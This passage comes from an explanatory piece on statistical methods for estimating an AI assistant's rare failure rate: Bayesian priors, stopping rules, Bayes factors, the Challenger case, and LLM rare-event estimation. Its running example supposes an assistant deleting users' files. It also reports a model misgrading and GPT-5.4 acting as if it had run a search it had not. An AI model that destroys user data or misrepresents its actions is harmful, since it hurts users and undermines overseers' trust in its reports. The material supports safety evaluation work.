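The failure rules out a rate of zero, so only the Gamma part of the prior remains, and it updates as before. After one failure in 10,000 trials, its mean is 1.5/60,000, or 25 per million. The estimate has risen 25-fold, compared with less than threefold for the weak prior without a lump at zero. The break-even point also rises, from 1,000,000 trials to 1,450,000. A person who was nearly certain that the assistant could never fail should therefore change their estimate more than one who thought failures were rare, even though both started with the same expected rate.

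This happens only if the failure is genuine. If a user might have deleted the files and blamed the assistant, a report is possible even at a rate of zero. Suppose there is a 1% chance that 10,000 trials would produce one mistaken report, whatever the true rate. After one unverified report, the person should still give the block about a 52% chance of being perfect. Checking whether the failure happened therefore matters more to this person than to anyone whose prior excluded zero.

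### Littlewood and Wright's reactor tests

A developer who finds a failure will usually try to fix it, and must then decide how much to test the repaired system. Littlewood and Wright worked out an answer in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (1997), after one of them took part in discussions about the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. A trial, which they call a *demand*, was a set of simulated sensor readings that should trigger a safe shutdown.

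The electricity company wanted to show that the software failed on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. This was a modest target because the reactor had other protection, including a simple backup system without software. The company had a simulator that could produce realistic demands, and everyone agreed that they could tell whether the software had handled each one correctly. The test was to be 5,000 demands without a failure, slightly more than the number needed for a 99% confidence bound.

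If the software failed, the company would have to find and remove the fault. The regulator proposed treating the repaired software as new and making it pass the original test from the beginning. This seemed cautious because it gave the software no credit for the demands it had handled correctly before the failure.

Littlewood and Wright objected that it also ignored the failure. An early failure suggests that the developers did poor work or that the system is too complicated, and the repaired version comes from the same people and design. A company that may restart the test as often as it likes will also pass eventually, even if its repairs achieve nothing. Software with a failure probability of exactly 1 in 1,000 per demand would get through 4,602 demands without a failure about 1% of the time.

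#### How many more demands after a failure

They kept the old results and updated a uniform prior. After r failures in n demands, Beta(1, 1) becomes Beta(1 + r, 1 + n − r). The software passes once the posterior probability that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 reaches 99%. That takes 4,602 demands in total with no failures, 6,635 with one, and 8,402 with two.

Only the totals matter, so the length of the next test is 6,635 demands minus the number already run. If the first failure comes on demand 1,000, the repaired software must handle another 5,635 demands without failing. If it comes on the first demand, the software must handle 6,634 more, and if it comes on demand 4,602, the last of the original test, 2,033 more.

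The break-even point for the length of the next test is a failure on demand 2,033, which leaves exactly 4,602 demands to go. (The earlier break-even point concerned the mean failure rate.) The regulator's approach of restarting from scratch is too lenient if the software fails before then and stricter than the Bayesian rule if it fails later. It is most lenient when the software fails almost immediately.

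The paper also works through an example with two failures. The first comes on demand 1,200, which leaves 6,635 − 1,200 = 5,435 further demands, although the paper prints 5,335. The repaired software fails after another 2,500 demands, or 3,700 in all, so the third test must run for 8,402 − 3,700 = 4,702 demands without a failure.

The AI assistant's target is 1,000 times stricter, so the required number of trials grows in proportion. To be 99% sure that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000,000, a tester with a uniform prior would need about 4.61 million trials without a failure, or 6.64 million with one. If the assistant deleted files on trial 10,000, the developer would have to run another 6.63 million trials without a deletion, about two million more than if they restarted the original test.

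#### Why the frequentist totals are larger by one

The equivalent frequentist totals are 4,603 trials with no failures and 6,636 with one, each one trial more than the Bayesian figure. The case with no failures shows why. A frequentist requires 0.999^n, the chance of n successes in a row at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, to be at most 1%. Under a uniform prior, the posterior probability that the failure rate exceeds 1 in 1,000 is 0.999^(n+1), so the prior has the same effect as one additional trial.

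The same holds for any number of failures. Among n + 1 random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the (r + 1)th smallest follows the Beta(r + 1, n − r + 1) distribution, which is also the posterior after r failures in n demands. This number is below 0.001 exactly when at least r + 1 of the numbers are. So the Bayesian probability that the software meets its target equals the chance of at least r + 1 failures in n + 1 trials at a rate of 1 in 1,000. The frequentist calculation uses the same chance with n trials, so it takes one more trial than the Bayesian one to reach 99%.

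Littlewood and Wright thought the agreement was useful for persuading frequentists, who could treat the uniform prior as roughly matching their own assumptions. But only the Bayesian result is a probability that this particular system meets the target.

#### Predicting the next demands

Littlewood and Wright were dissatisfied even with the Bayesian version of the target. A 99% probability that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 leaves a 1% probability that it is higher, possibly much higher. Reactor operators want to know whether the software will work the next time they need it and the times after that. Littlewood and Wright therefore proposed a second rule, which requires a high enough probability that the software will handle a stated number of future demands without failing.

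To compare the rules fairly, their requirements were chosen so that 4,602 failure-free demands would just satisfy each one. One requirement was a 99% chance of no failures in the next 46 demands. Once a failure occurs, the rules require different total numbers of demands.

| Failures so far | Total demands for 99% confidence in a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Total demands for a 99% chance of no failure in the next 46 |
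|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 |

After the first failure, the prediction rule requires a larger increase in demands than the confidence rule because it depends on the posterior mean. Under a uniform prior, the mean after r failures in n demands is (r + 1)/(n + 2), and the chance of a failure in the next 46 demands is roughly 46 times that. The first failure doubles r + 1 from 1 to 2, so the number of demands must also roughly double to return the chance to its previous level. The confidence rule depends on the upper end of the posterior, and it requires only 44% more demands after the first failure.

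Under the prediction rule, the next test is always longer than the original one. Even if the software fails on demand 4,602, it must then handle another 4,627 without a failure. Littlewood and Wright proved that this holds whenever the prediction covers more than one future demand. They preferred the rule for that reason, because it matches the intuition that a failed test is bad news no matter when the failure occurs.

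#### What the repair changes

Both rules assume that the repair leaves the failure rate unchanged, even though removing a fault should make the software safer. Littlewood and Wright defended this assumption by pointing out that nobody knows how much the removed fault contributed to the overall rate. Limited evidence suggested that the contributions of different faults vary by several orders of magnitude, and that some faults hardly matter.

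The assumption is too lenient if the repair makes the software less reliable. The regulator wanted to treat the repaired software as an unknown system because a new fault could raise the failure rate by any amount. Littlewood and Wright acknowledged that their model left out this possibility and that including it would require even more testing. This omission matters especially for an AI assistant if the developer responds to a deletion by retraining the model, because retraining can change how it behaves on requests unrelated to files.

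## Bayes factors: comparing the claim with a named rival

The Bayesian updates above need a prior over every possible failure rate, and the developer and the critic may never agree on one. A Bayes factor doesn't need that prior, because it compares only how probable the failure report is under the developer's rate and under the critic's. In *Bayes Factors*, Kass and Raftery (1995) trace the method to a 1935 paper by Harold Jeffreys and to Alan Turing, who arrived at it independently at about the same time.

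### The two formulas

The probability of exactly one failure in n trials is about np × exp(−np). Dividing its value at the rival rate by its value at the claimed rate gives the Bayes factor for an exactly-one report:

(p1/p0) × exp(−n(p1 − p0)).

The n in front of each exponential cancels, leaving one part for the failure and one for the successes. The failure contributes p1/p0, which is 100 for the critic's and developer's rates. Each success lowers the Bayes factor by about 0.01%, because successes are slightly less likely at the critic's rate. Roughly 7,000 successes halve the Bayes factor, and roughly 46,500 bring it down to 1, cancelling the effect of the failure.

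For an at-least-one report, the same division gives

(1 − exp(−n × p1)) / (1 − exp(−n × p0)).

This formula has no separate term for successes, since nobody has counted them. The table gives both Bayes factors for the running example.

| Trials (n) | Exactly-one report | At-least-one report |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 91 | 95 |
| 10,000 | 37 | 64 |
| 100,000 | 0.005 | 10.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 10^−41 | 1.6 |

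Kass and Raftery suggest rough labels for Bayes factors: 1 to 3 is barely worth mentioning, 3 to 20 is positive evidence, 20 to 150 is strong, and anything higher is very strong. For values below 1, the same labels apply to the reciprocal, as evidence for the claim. One failure in 10,000 trials is strong evidence for the critic's rate over the developer's, whether the report is of exactly one failure or at least one. With 100,000 trials, a report of exactly one failure favours the developer's rate by about 200 to 1, while a report of at least one still favours the critic's.

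### Why a full check changes the verdict

At 100,000 trials, the critic's rate predicts 10 deletions and the developer's predicts 0.1. One deletion differs from each prediction by a factor of ten, but it is much more likely under the developer's rate. The probability of exactly one deletion is about 9% under the developer's rate and about 0.05% under the critic's. If somebody has checked every trial, finding only one deletion is strong evidence against the critic's rate.

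A user's complaint about one deletion is not evidence that no others occurred. As the number of trials grows, at least one deletion becomes almost certain at both rates and the Bayes factor approaches 1, so a complaint alone from a very large deployment barely helps us choose between the rates.

The figure of 10^−41 is somewhat suspect because it assumes a perfect check. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the person who claimed to have checked all 1,000,000 trials stopped after finding one deletion. The probability of the report is then about 1% at the critic's rate, nearly all of it from the careless check, and about 37% at the developer's rate. The Bayes factor becomes 0.027, which favours the developer's rate by 37 to 1. This is still strong evidence, but allowing for a small chance of a careless check has reduced it from 41 orders of magnitude to less than two.

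### From a Bayes factor to a belief

A Bayes factor becomes a belief only when someone combines it with prior odds, the probability of the rival divided by the probability of the claim. Kass and Raftery give the rule:

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds.

Suppose an observer gives the critic's rate a 5% probability and the developer's 95%, so the prior odds are 1 to 19. A report of exactly one failure in 10,000 trials has a Bayes factor of 37.2. The posterior odds are then 37.2/19, or 1.96, which makes the critic's rate about 66% probable. A report of at least one failure would instead make it 77% probable.

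The number of trials matters just as much on this scale. A report of at least one failure in 1,000,000 trials raises the same observer's 5% to only 7.7%, while a report of exactly one failure in 100,000 trials lowers the 5% to about 0.03%.

People with different priors can use the same Bayes factor. A report of exactly one failure in 10,000 trials raises the probability of the critic's rate from 1% to 27% for one observer, and from 50% to 97% for another. Whether 66% or 97% is high enough depends on the decision. Kass and Raftery cite the forensic statistician Evett, who argued that forensic evidence alone should convict a defendant only if the odds of guilt are at least 1,000 to 1.

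All of these percentages depend on the assumption that the true rate is one of the two named rates. If it could also be 1 in 100,000, we would have to assign some of the probability to that rate.

### When the p-value and the Bayes factor disagree

After one failure in 46,500 trials, the p-value is 0.045, so a tester working at the 5% level rejects the developer's claim. The Bayes factor for a report of exactly one failure is 1, because that result has a probability of about 4.4% under both the developer's rate and the critic's. Between 46,500 and 51,300 trials, the tester still rejects the developer's claim, even though the evidence slightly favours that claim over the critic's rate.

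The 50,000-trial test described earlier, which rejects the claim after any failure, shows how this happens. Its chance of rejecting the claim is 99.3% at the rival rate and 4.9% at the claimed rate. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues, 2015) calls the first chance divided by the second the rejection ratio, which here is about 20. This equals the Bayes factor for a report of at least one failure, because the test rejects the claim exactly when there is at least one failure.

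Once the tester has counted exactly one failure, the Bayes factor drops from 20 to 0.71, because a single failure is typical of a false alarm. If the developer is right, 97.5% of the tests that reject the claim do so because of a single failure, compared with only 3.4% if the critic is right, since the test would then produce five failures on average. A second failure would multiply the Bayes factor by 100, to 71, which is strong evidence for the critic.

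Bayarri and colleagues recommend reporting the rejection ratio when planning a test and the Bayes factor once the results are in. They argue that frequentists can accept this because the Bayes factor also has a frequentist justification. In the 50,000-trial test, for example, if the developer's claim is true, the average Bayes factor across the tests that reject it equals the rejection ratio of 20. Most of those tests have a Bayes factor of 0.71, but a few with several failures have very large ones.

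Medical statistics has the same problem. Sellke, Bayarri and Berger (2001), in *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses*, imagine a long series of drug trials in which half the drugs have a negligible effect. Among the trials with a p-value close to 0.05, at least 23% involve one of these drugs, and the share is typically close to 50%. Sellke and colleagues call it an "egregious mistake" to report a p-value of 0.049 only as below 0.05. A tester makes a similar mistake by reporting that the assistant failed its 50,000-trial test without giving the number of failures.

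Very large samples can widen the gap between significance tests and Bayes factors. Kass and Raftery describe a sociological study of 113,556 cases in which a simple model accounted for 99.7% of the measured variation. A standard significance test decisively rejected the model, but the Bayes factor favoured it over the alternative. Sociologists had begun to ignore significance tests in such cases and rely on common sense.

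The disagreement depends partly on how the developer words the claim. According to Berger (2003), it arises mainly when people test a precise value, and the two approaches often give similar numbers for a one-sided claim such as "at most 1 in 1,000,000". The numbers are identical if an observer's prior gives equal weight to every tenfold range of rates, such as 1 in 10,000,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000. After exactly one failure in n trials, this observer's posterior probability that the rate is at most p0 is 1 − exp(−n × p0), which is also the p-value. With 46,500 trials, the observer gives the developer's claim a probability of 4.5%.

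A frequentist can add that the test wasn't designed to choose between the developer and the critic, who could both be wrong. One failure in 46,500 trials fits a rate of 1 in 46,500 much better than it fits either of their rates.

### The largest Bayes factor any rival can reach

The best rival for an exactly-one report is easy to find. The logarithm of the Bayes factor is

ln(p1) − ln(p0) − n × p1 + n × p0.

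Its slope with respect to p1 is 1/p1 − n, which is positive while p1 is below 1/n and negative above it. The Bayes factor therefore peaks at p1 = 1/n, the observed frequency. Substituting that value and writing x for n × p0, the expected count under the claim, gives a maximum of

exp(x − 1)/x, for x below 1.

| Trials (n) | Expected count under the claim (x) | Best rival | Largest Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
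| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 368 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 37 |
| 50,000 | 0.05 | 1 in 50,000 | 7.7 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 4.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | none | 1 |

Once the expected count under the developer's rate reaches 1, no higher rate predicts exactly one failure better. The maximum Bayes factor also applies to a critic who spreads belief over many rates, because that critic's Bayes factor is a weighted average of the factors for the individual rates and cannot exceed the largest of them. At 10,000 trials, the critic's rate of 1 in 10,000 is the best possible rival, so the running example's Bayes factor of 37 is the largest that a report of exactly one failure can produce against the developer's claim.

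At the 5% threshold of 51,300 trials, the maximum Bayes factor against the claim is about 7.5. An observer who starts with even odds and compares the claim with the rival that fits best in hindsight should still give the claim a probability of about 12%. Berger and Delampady (1987), in *Testing Precise Hypotheses*, reached a similar conclusion for normal and binomial data. They found that the lowest support a tested hypothesis could receive across wide classes of priors was much larger than the p-value.

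Sellke and colleagues offer a shortcut that requires only the p-value. Under fairly general conditions, the Bayes factor against a precise hypothesis is at most 1/(−e × p × ln(p)), where p is the p-value and e is about 2.718. This maximum is about 2.5 to 1 for a p-value of 0.05 and about 8 to 1 for a p-value of 0.01.

This shortcut sets the maximum Bayes factor too low for one AI failure. The true maximum is about 7.5 for a p-value of 0.05 and 37 for a p-value of 0.01, several times what the shortcut allows. Sellke and colleagues assumed continuous data, for which a result with a p-value of 0.05 is the weakest within the most extreme 5%, but failures come in whole numbers. At 51,300 trials, one failure has a p-value of 0.05 and two failures have a p-value of about 0.0013, so nearly all of the 5% is the probability of exactly one failure. The maximum Bayes factor is therefore close to 1/(e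 × p), without the logarithm that lowers the shortcut's limit.

For at-least-one reports, the maximum Bayes factor is simply one divided by the p-value, because the top of the fraction is a probability and cannot exceed 1, while the bottom is the p-value. One deletion known to have happened somewhere in 10,000 trials can therefore count against the developer's claim by at most about 100 to 1. For one known to have happened somewhere in 1,000,000 trials, the maximum is 1.6 to 1, which is weak evidence whichever rival is chosen.

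### Does the answer depend on the rival?

For an exactly-one report, the choice of rival can change which side the evidence supports. With 100,000 trials, the critic's rate of 1 in 10,000 gives a Bayes factor of 0.005, which is very strong support for the developer. If the critic had suspected a rate of 1 in 100,000 instead, the same data would give a Bayes factor of 10 × exp(−0.9), or 4.1, which counts against the developer.

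Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes factor reversal paradox*, argues that reversals like this undermine the Bayes factor as an objective measure of evidence. Lovric tested the hypothesis that bell-curve measurements have a true mean of zero. The rival hypothesis is a spread of possible means, whose width the analyst must choose. In an example with 50 observations and a p-value of 0.046, a spread with a standard deviation of 0.8 gives slight evidence against a zero mean, and one of 1.5 gives slight evidence for it. Lovric proved that for every result significant at the 5% level in this model, there is a width at which the Bayes factor switches from one side to the other. Lovric adds that frequentists may disagree about what a p-value means, but they all calculate the same one from the same data.

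The evidence in that example is weak in both directions. In a second example, with 5,000 observations and a p-value of 0.05, the Bayes factor ranges from about 1.6 to 1 against the hypothesis to more than 20 to 1 in its favour. An AI developer could exploit the same freedom to choose the rival. Exactly one failure in 10,000 trials has a p-value of 0.01, and it is strong evidence against the claim when the rival is the critic's rate. But a developer who compared the claim with a rate of 1 in 1,000 could report that the same result supported the claim by 22 to 1.

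One reply is to publish a curve showing the Bayes factor for each possible rival. Datta, Guha and colleagues recommend this for common statistical tests in *On Bayes factor functions* (2025). In one of their examples, 100 observations produce a weak result, one standard error from zero. The curve shows strong evidence against effects larger than about a third of a standard deviation, but little evidence either way about very small ones. Readers can look up the Bayes factor for the effect size they care about.

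*A Bayes Factor Framework for Unified Parameter Estimation and Hypothesis Testing* (2024) describes a related "support curve", which holds the alternative fixed and varies the value under test. The curve can show other values that the data support as well as the one a researcher chose to test. The table below lists points on the curve for the developer's claim about the assistant.

| Rival rate | Exactly one failure in 10,000 trials | Exactly one failure in 100,000 trials | At least one failure in 100,000 trials |
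|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500,000 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.1 | 4.1 | 6.6 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 31 | 0.37 | 10.4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37 | 0.005 | 10.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.046 | 4 × 10^−41 | 10.5 |

With exactly one failure in 100,000 trials, the Bayes factor is 1 at a rival rate of about 1 in 27,000. The data favour a rival rate over the claim if it lies between the claimed rate and that point, and favour the claim if the rival rate is higher. With 10,000 trials, the crossing point is about 1 in 1,540. If we know only that at least one failure occurred, there is no crossing point above the claimed rate, because a higher rate always makes at least one failure more likely.

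This makes the reversal much less paradoxical. In 100,000 trials, we would expect ten failures at a rate of 1 in 10,000 and one at a rate of 1 in 100,000, so finding one failure should count against the first rate and for the second. Lovric's criticism still applies to anyone who publishes a single Bayes factor without naming the rival or explaining why they chose it. The curve also doesn't show how much to believe each rival, so two people can read it correctly and still disagree about the developer's claim.

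### The Challenger example

The loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger is a rare case where both rates and the number of trials are on record. Feynman reported that engineers put the failure rate at 1 in 100 and managers put it at 1 in 100,000, and NASA's *STS-51L* confirms the count of 25 missions. The first 24 missions had all returned, and nobody could have overlooked the loss of a Shuttle, so this is an exactly-one report.

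Treating the managers' figure as the claim and the engineers' as the rival, the exact binomial formula gives

(0.01/0.00001) × (0.99/0.99999)^24 = 786,

or about 790 to 1 in favour of the engineers. The loss multiplies the odds by 1,000, and the 24 successful flights reduce that by about a fifth. The Poisson formula gives 779, slightly less accurate here because a rate of 1 in 100 is not especially small.

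An observer who gave the engineers' estimate a 1% probability before the accident, and the managers' estimate 99%, should have raised the probability of the engineers' estimate to 89% afterwards. There were good reasons to start above 1%. Feynman cites a study of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 failed, or about 1 in 25. He thought careful selection and inspection of parts might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not as low as 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that the Shuttle carried people, so its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

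The calculation assumes that the risk was the same on every flight. Hamlin, a NASA analyst, gives some support for this in *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2011). Hamlin used 30 years of flight experience to work out the risk at earlier stages of the programme, and concluded that it had not improved appreciably over the first 25 flights.

The risk had also been far higher than either estimate. collectSPACE gives the study's figures as 1 in 9 for each of the first nine missions and 1 in 10 for the next 16, including Challenger's last. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, reproduce a slightly lower figure for the first flight, 1 in 12. They estimate that the actual risk before the 25th flight was about five times what a detailed analysis at the time would have predicted, mainly because nobody had appreciated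 the dangers that later destroyed Challenger and Columbia. They also list other predictions, including 1 in 35 and a range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000.

| Rate of loss per flight | Bayes factor against the managers' 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 98 |
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 786 |
| 1 in 35 | 1,425 |
| 1 in 25 (best fit) | 1,502 |
| 1 in 10 (later analysis) | 798 |

The accident was far more probable under every other rate in the table than under the managers' rate, so the case against their figure hardly depends on the choice of rival. The flight record barely helps choose between the engineers' estimate and the later one. One loss in 25 flights gives a Bayes factor of 1.02 between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, because the higher rate makes a loss more likely but 24 safe returns less likely. Hamlin could tell the two estimates apart only by using what engineers had since learned about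 how a Shuttle could fail.

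## The dispute over the prior

A Bayesian puts outside knowledge, such as Hamlin's understanding of how a Shuttle could fail, into the prior. Critics usually object that, after only one failure, the answer may reflect little besides that prior.

The AI assistant's estimated failure rate depends heavily on the choice of prior. The table shows how the estimates from the strong, weak and uniform priors used earlier would converge if the assistant kept failing at the critic's rate of 100 per million.

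| Record | Strong prior | Weak prior | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 failure in 10,000 trials | 1.1 per million | 2.9 | 200 |
| 100 failures in 1,000,000 trials | 10 | 67 | 101 |
| 10,000 failures in 100,000,000 trials | 91 | 99.5 | 100 |

Even a hundred failures leave a tenfold gap between the strong prior and the uniform one.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, a study of self-driving cars, explain that analysts tend to choose a prior because its shape looks plausible or keeps the algebra simple. Choosing a complete distribution commits them to a probability for every range of failure rates, including ranges they know nothing about. These extra assumptions do no harm when the data outweigh the prior, but with few or no failures the conclusions are "seriously sensitive" to them.

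A Bayesian can reply by basing the prior on evidence, or by stating only a few beliefs and reporting the worst-case answer consistent with them.

### What a failure-free test contributes

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a safety evaluation in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini was tested for misgrading and showed none in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 in 930.

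One can turn such a record into a prior by starting from the Jeffreys prior, a Gamma distribution with a = 0.5 and b = 0 that acts like half a failure in no trials, and adding the 2,800 successes. The result is Gamma(0.5, 2,800), with a mean of 1.8 failures per 10,000 trials. In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) add the same half-failure to their counts so that a type of misbehaviour with no recorded cases does not get a rate of zero.

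Suppose the file-deleting assistant had this test record and then deleted one user's files in 10,000 uses. The posterior mean would be 1.5/12,800, or 1.2 per 10,000, which is a third lower than before the result. The estimate falls because 10,000 is above the break-even number of trials, 5,600. The result is still bad for the developer, because the failure makes rates close to zero much less believable. The probability that the rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000,000 falls from 6% to 0.1%.

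The successes in this prior come from the test, but the half-failure is an assumption. After the test, someone who started with a = 1 would expect 3.6 failures per 10,000 trials, and someone who started with a = 0.01 would expect 0.036. After the failure, the first person's estimate falls to 1.6 and the second person's rises to 0.79. They disagree about whether the failure is good or bad news, but their estimates now differ by a factor of about two instead of 100.

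A short test also can't support a claim as strong as the developer's. Starting from half a failure, the mean failure rate falls to 1 per million only after 500,000 trials without a failure, which gives the weak prior in the table above.

### Estimating rates too low to count

Several research groups have tried to estimate a model's failure rate with fewer trials by making the model fail more often, measuring the higher rate, and inferring the original rate from it.

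*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* does this by importance sampling. The researchers shift the model's internal signals in a direction that makes harmful answers more likely, and collect answers from this deliberately less safe version. They then correct for the change by weighting each harmful answer:

estimated rate = (1/k) × the sum, over the harmful answers, of (probability under the original model / probability under the less safe version),

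where k is the number of answers collected. For example, if 100 of 500 answers are harmful and the original model is 2,000 times less likely to write each one, the estimate is 0.2/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. The method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

Reichherzer and colleagues extrapolate instead. In their main example, they trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to compare secret passwords in a way that always takes the same time. The model fails if it writes an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak information. Two thousand runs typically produced no failures. They estimated the rate in three steps:

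1. They compared the model's word-by-word probabilities before and after the safety training, and pushed the model back along that difference, past its original state, until failures became common.
2. They chose a setting where the logarithm of the failure rate still appeared to rise in a straight line. At that setting, 124 of 1,024 runs failed.
3. They used the probabilities of those 124 answers to work out the slope of the line, and followed it back down to the trained model.

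In 37 of 41 test cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of the rate the researchers had counted directly. The counted rates were as low as a few in 100,000. On longer pieces of code, one estimate was about an eighth of the counted rate and another was five times that rate.

The researchers also tried importance sampling on the same answers. It was often more accurate, but it failed badly when the less safe version rarely made the mistakes that the trained model makes. In one such case it estimated about 1/75 of the counted rate, while extrapolation came within a third of it. An auditor without a direct count can't tell which situation applies.

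Estimates this accurate would make a useful prior. A Gamma prior with a = 2.7 puts about 90% of its probability within a factor of three of its mean, which is roughly how often the extrapolated estimates came that close. If the same method estimated the assistant's failure rate at 1 in 1,000,000, b would be 2.7 million, and one failure in 10,000 trials would raise the estimate only to 1.4 per million. About a thousand labelled runs would then influence the estimate as much as 2.7 million ordinary trials.

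That is too generous for now, because nobody has tested the extrapolation at rates as low as 1 in 1,000,000. The evidence comes from one model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code, and the method needs access to the model before and after its safety training. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* compares other methods at rates down to one in a billion, though only on very small models. Some often found no input that triggered the rare event and returned an estimate of zero, while another tended to overestimate. The paper suggests that the method that overestimates may be preferable in audits for catastrophic risks. It makes sense for a prior to err upwards too, since a false zero would make the developer's claim look certain.

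### The mix of requests

Importance sampling and extrapolation both start from a chosen set of prompts. The failure rate in everyday use is an average over whatever people ask, so it can change even if the model doesn't. Suppose the assistant deletes files in response to 1% of requests with a certain wording, and never otherwise. If one request in 10,000 has that wording, the overall rate is 1 in 1,000,000, as the developer claims. If one request in 100 has it, the rate is 1 in 10,000, as the critic suspects.

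Real models can be this sensitive. In the importance-sampling study, another AI model reworded harmful questions without trying to trick the models under test. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was just under 1 in 1,000,000, but it was 19% for the worst of 25 rewordings.

Williams and colleagues come closest to supplying the real mix. They take conversations that users had with an earlier OpenAI model, remove identifying details, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated grader counts the misbehaviour, and the researchers compare this forecast with the rate after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold, when forecasting how often the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast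 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2.

Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and live systems. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, which suggests that the mix of requests changed little between these releases. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that each type of misbehaviour would be as common as in the previous model, though they were better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half. The previous model's record is therefore a reasonable basis for a prior, as long as the new model isn't very different.

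The simulation is much less useful for failures as rare as the developer claims. At a rate of 1 in 1,000,000, a million simulated conversations would contain no deletions 37% of the time. An assistant that deletes files is also harder to simulate than a chatbot, because its behaviour depends on the files it finds, and running an untested model on real files could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. For coding work, Williams and colleagues used a second model to imitate the computer system's responses. Another model did no better than chance at telling these runs from real ones.

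Outsiders usually lack the developer's conversations. When forecasts used a public collection of older chats instead, the average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, can estimate rare behaviour in commercial models without seeing their internals, but they use artificially generated prompts. They present their probabilities as reference measures, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence".

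Evidence from old conditions also has limited value in new ones. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example about self-driving cars. An assessor begins 80% confident that the car is safe enough and fairly sure that the new conditions are no harder than the old. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new conditions, a cautious calculation gives 84.4% confidence. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions raises this only to about 90%, and the gain is already levelling off.

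### Assuming as little as possible

*Conservative Bayesian inference* avoids choosing a complete prior. The assessor states only beliefs they can defend, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Infinitely many priors fit that statement. The method finds the one that gives the least favourable posterior, and the assessor can treat the result as a guarantee for every prior in the set.

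The least favourable prior takes the probability the assessor has stated for each range of failure rates and puts all of it on a single rate in that range. The calculation then only requires finding the worst rate in each range.

Suppose an observer is 90% confident in the developer's claim that the assistant's failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000,000, and states no other beliefs. A check of 10,000 trials then finds one failure. The worst prior for the claim puts the 90% on a rate of zero, where a failure is impossible, so the probability of the claim drops to zero. The most favourable prior puts the other 10% on rates near 100%, where 9,999 successes are practically impossible, so the probability of the claim rises to almost 100%. The observer's one stated belief therefore leaves the posterior anywhere between these extremes.

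Adding more beliefs narrows the range only slightly. If the observer is also certain that the rate lies between 1 in 10,000,000 and 1 in 1,000, the claim's probability given the same evidence can still be anywhere from 2.4% to 99.5%. Robust Bayesian analysis, a related approach, gives both ends of this range to show how much the conclusion depends on the prior, while conservative inference gives only the lower end.

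Salako and Muhammad measured the cost of this caution by returning to Littlewood and Wright's requirement that the reactor software have about a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands without a failure. They kept only three facts about the uniform prior that Littlewood and Wright had used:

- there is a 0.0001% probability that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000,000;
- there is a 0.0099% probability that it is between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000;
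- there is a 99.99% probability that it is higher.

They then found the number of demands required under the worst prior that fits these facts, and repeated the calculation with the upper boundary at 1 in 50,000.

| Failures so far | Uniform prior | Worst prior, boundary at 1 in 10,000 | Worst prior, boundary at 1 in 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 | 39,294 |
| 1 | 9,229 | about 61,140 (printed as 52,320) | 59,357 |

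The printed figure of 52,320 demands is too low. With that many demands, a prior concentrated on rates of zero, 1 in 10,000 and about 1 in 4,200 fits the three facts but gives only a 98.95% chance of success, short of the 99.01% required. Meeting the requirement under every permitted prior takes about 61,140 demands.

With no failures, the worst prior requires about ten times as many demands as the uniform one. The uniform prior spreads most of its probability over high failure rates, which a few thousand successes rule out. The worst prior moves all of that probability to about 1 in 4,200, which is just too high to meet the requirement but low enough that it takes tens of thousands of successes to make it implausible. The uniform prior is already very pessimistic, and an assessor with good evidence for the software could state more favourable beliefs and need fewer demands.

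### Why one failure can reduce the guarantee to zero

If the assessor divides the possible failure rates into only two ranges, a single failure reduces the guaranteed chance of future success to zero, however many successes came with it. The worst prior assigns all of the lower range's probability to a rate of zero, which the failure rules out, and all of the upper range's probability to a rate close to 100%. Thousands of successes would be very unlikely at that rate, but it still receives all the posterior probability because no other rate in the prior is consistent with the failure.

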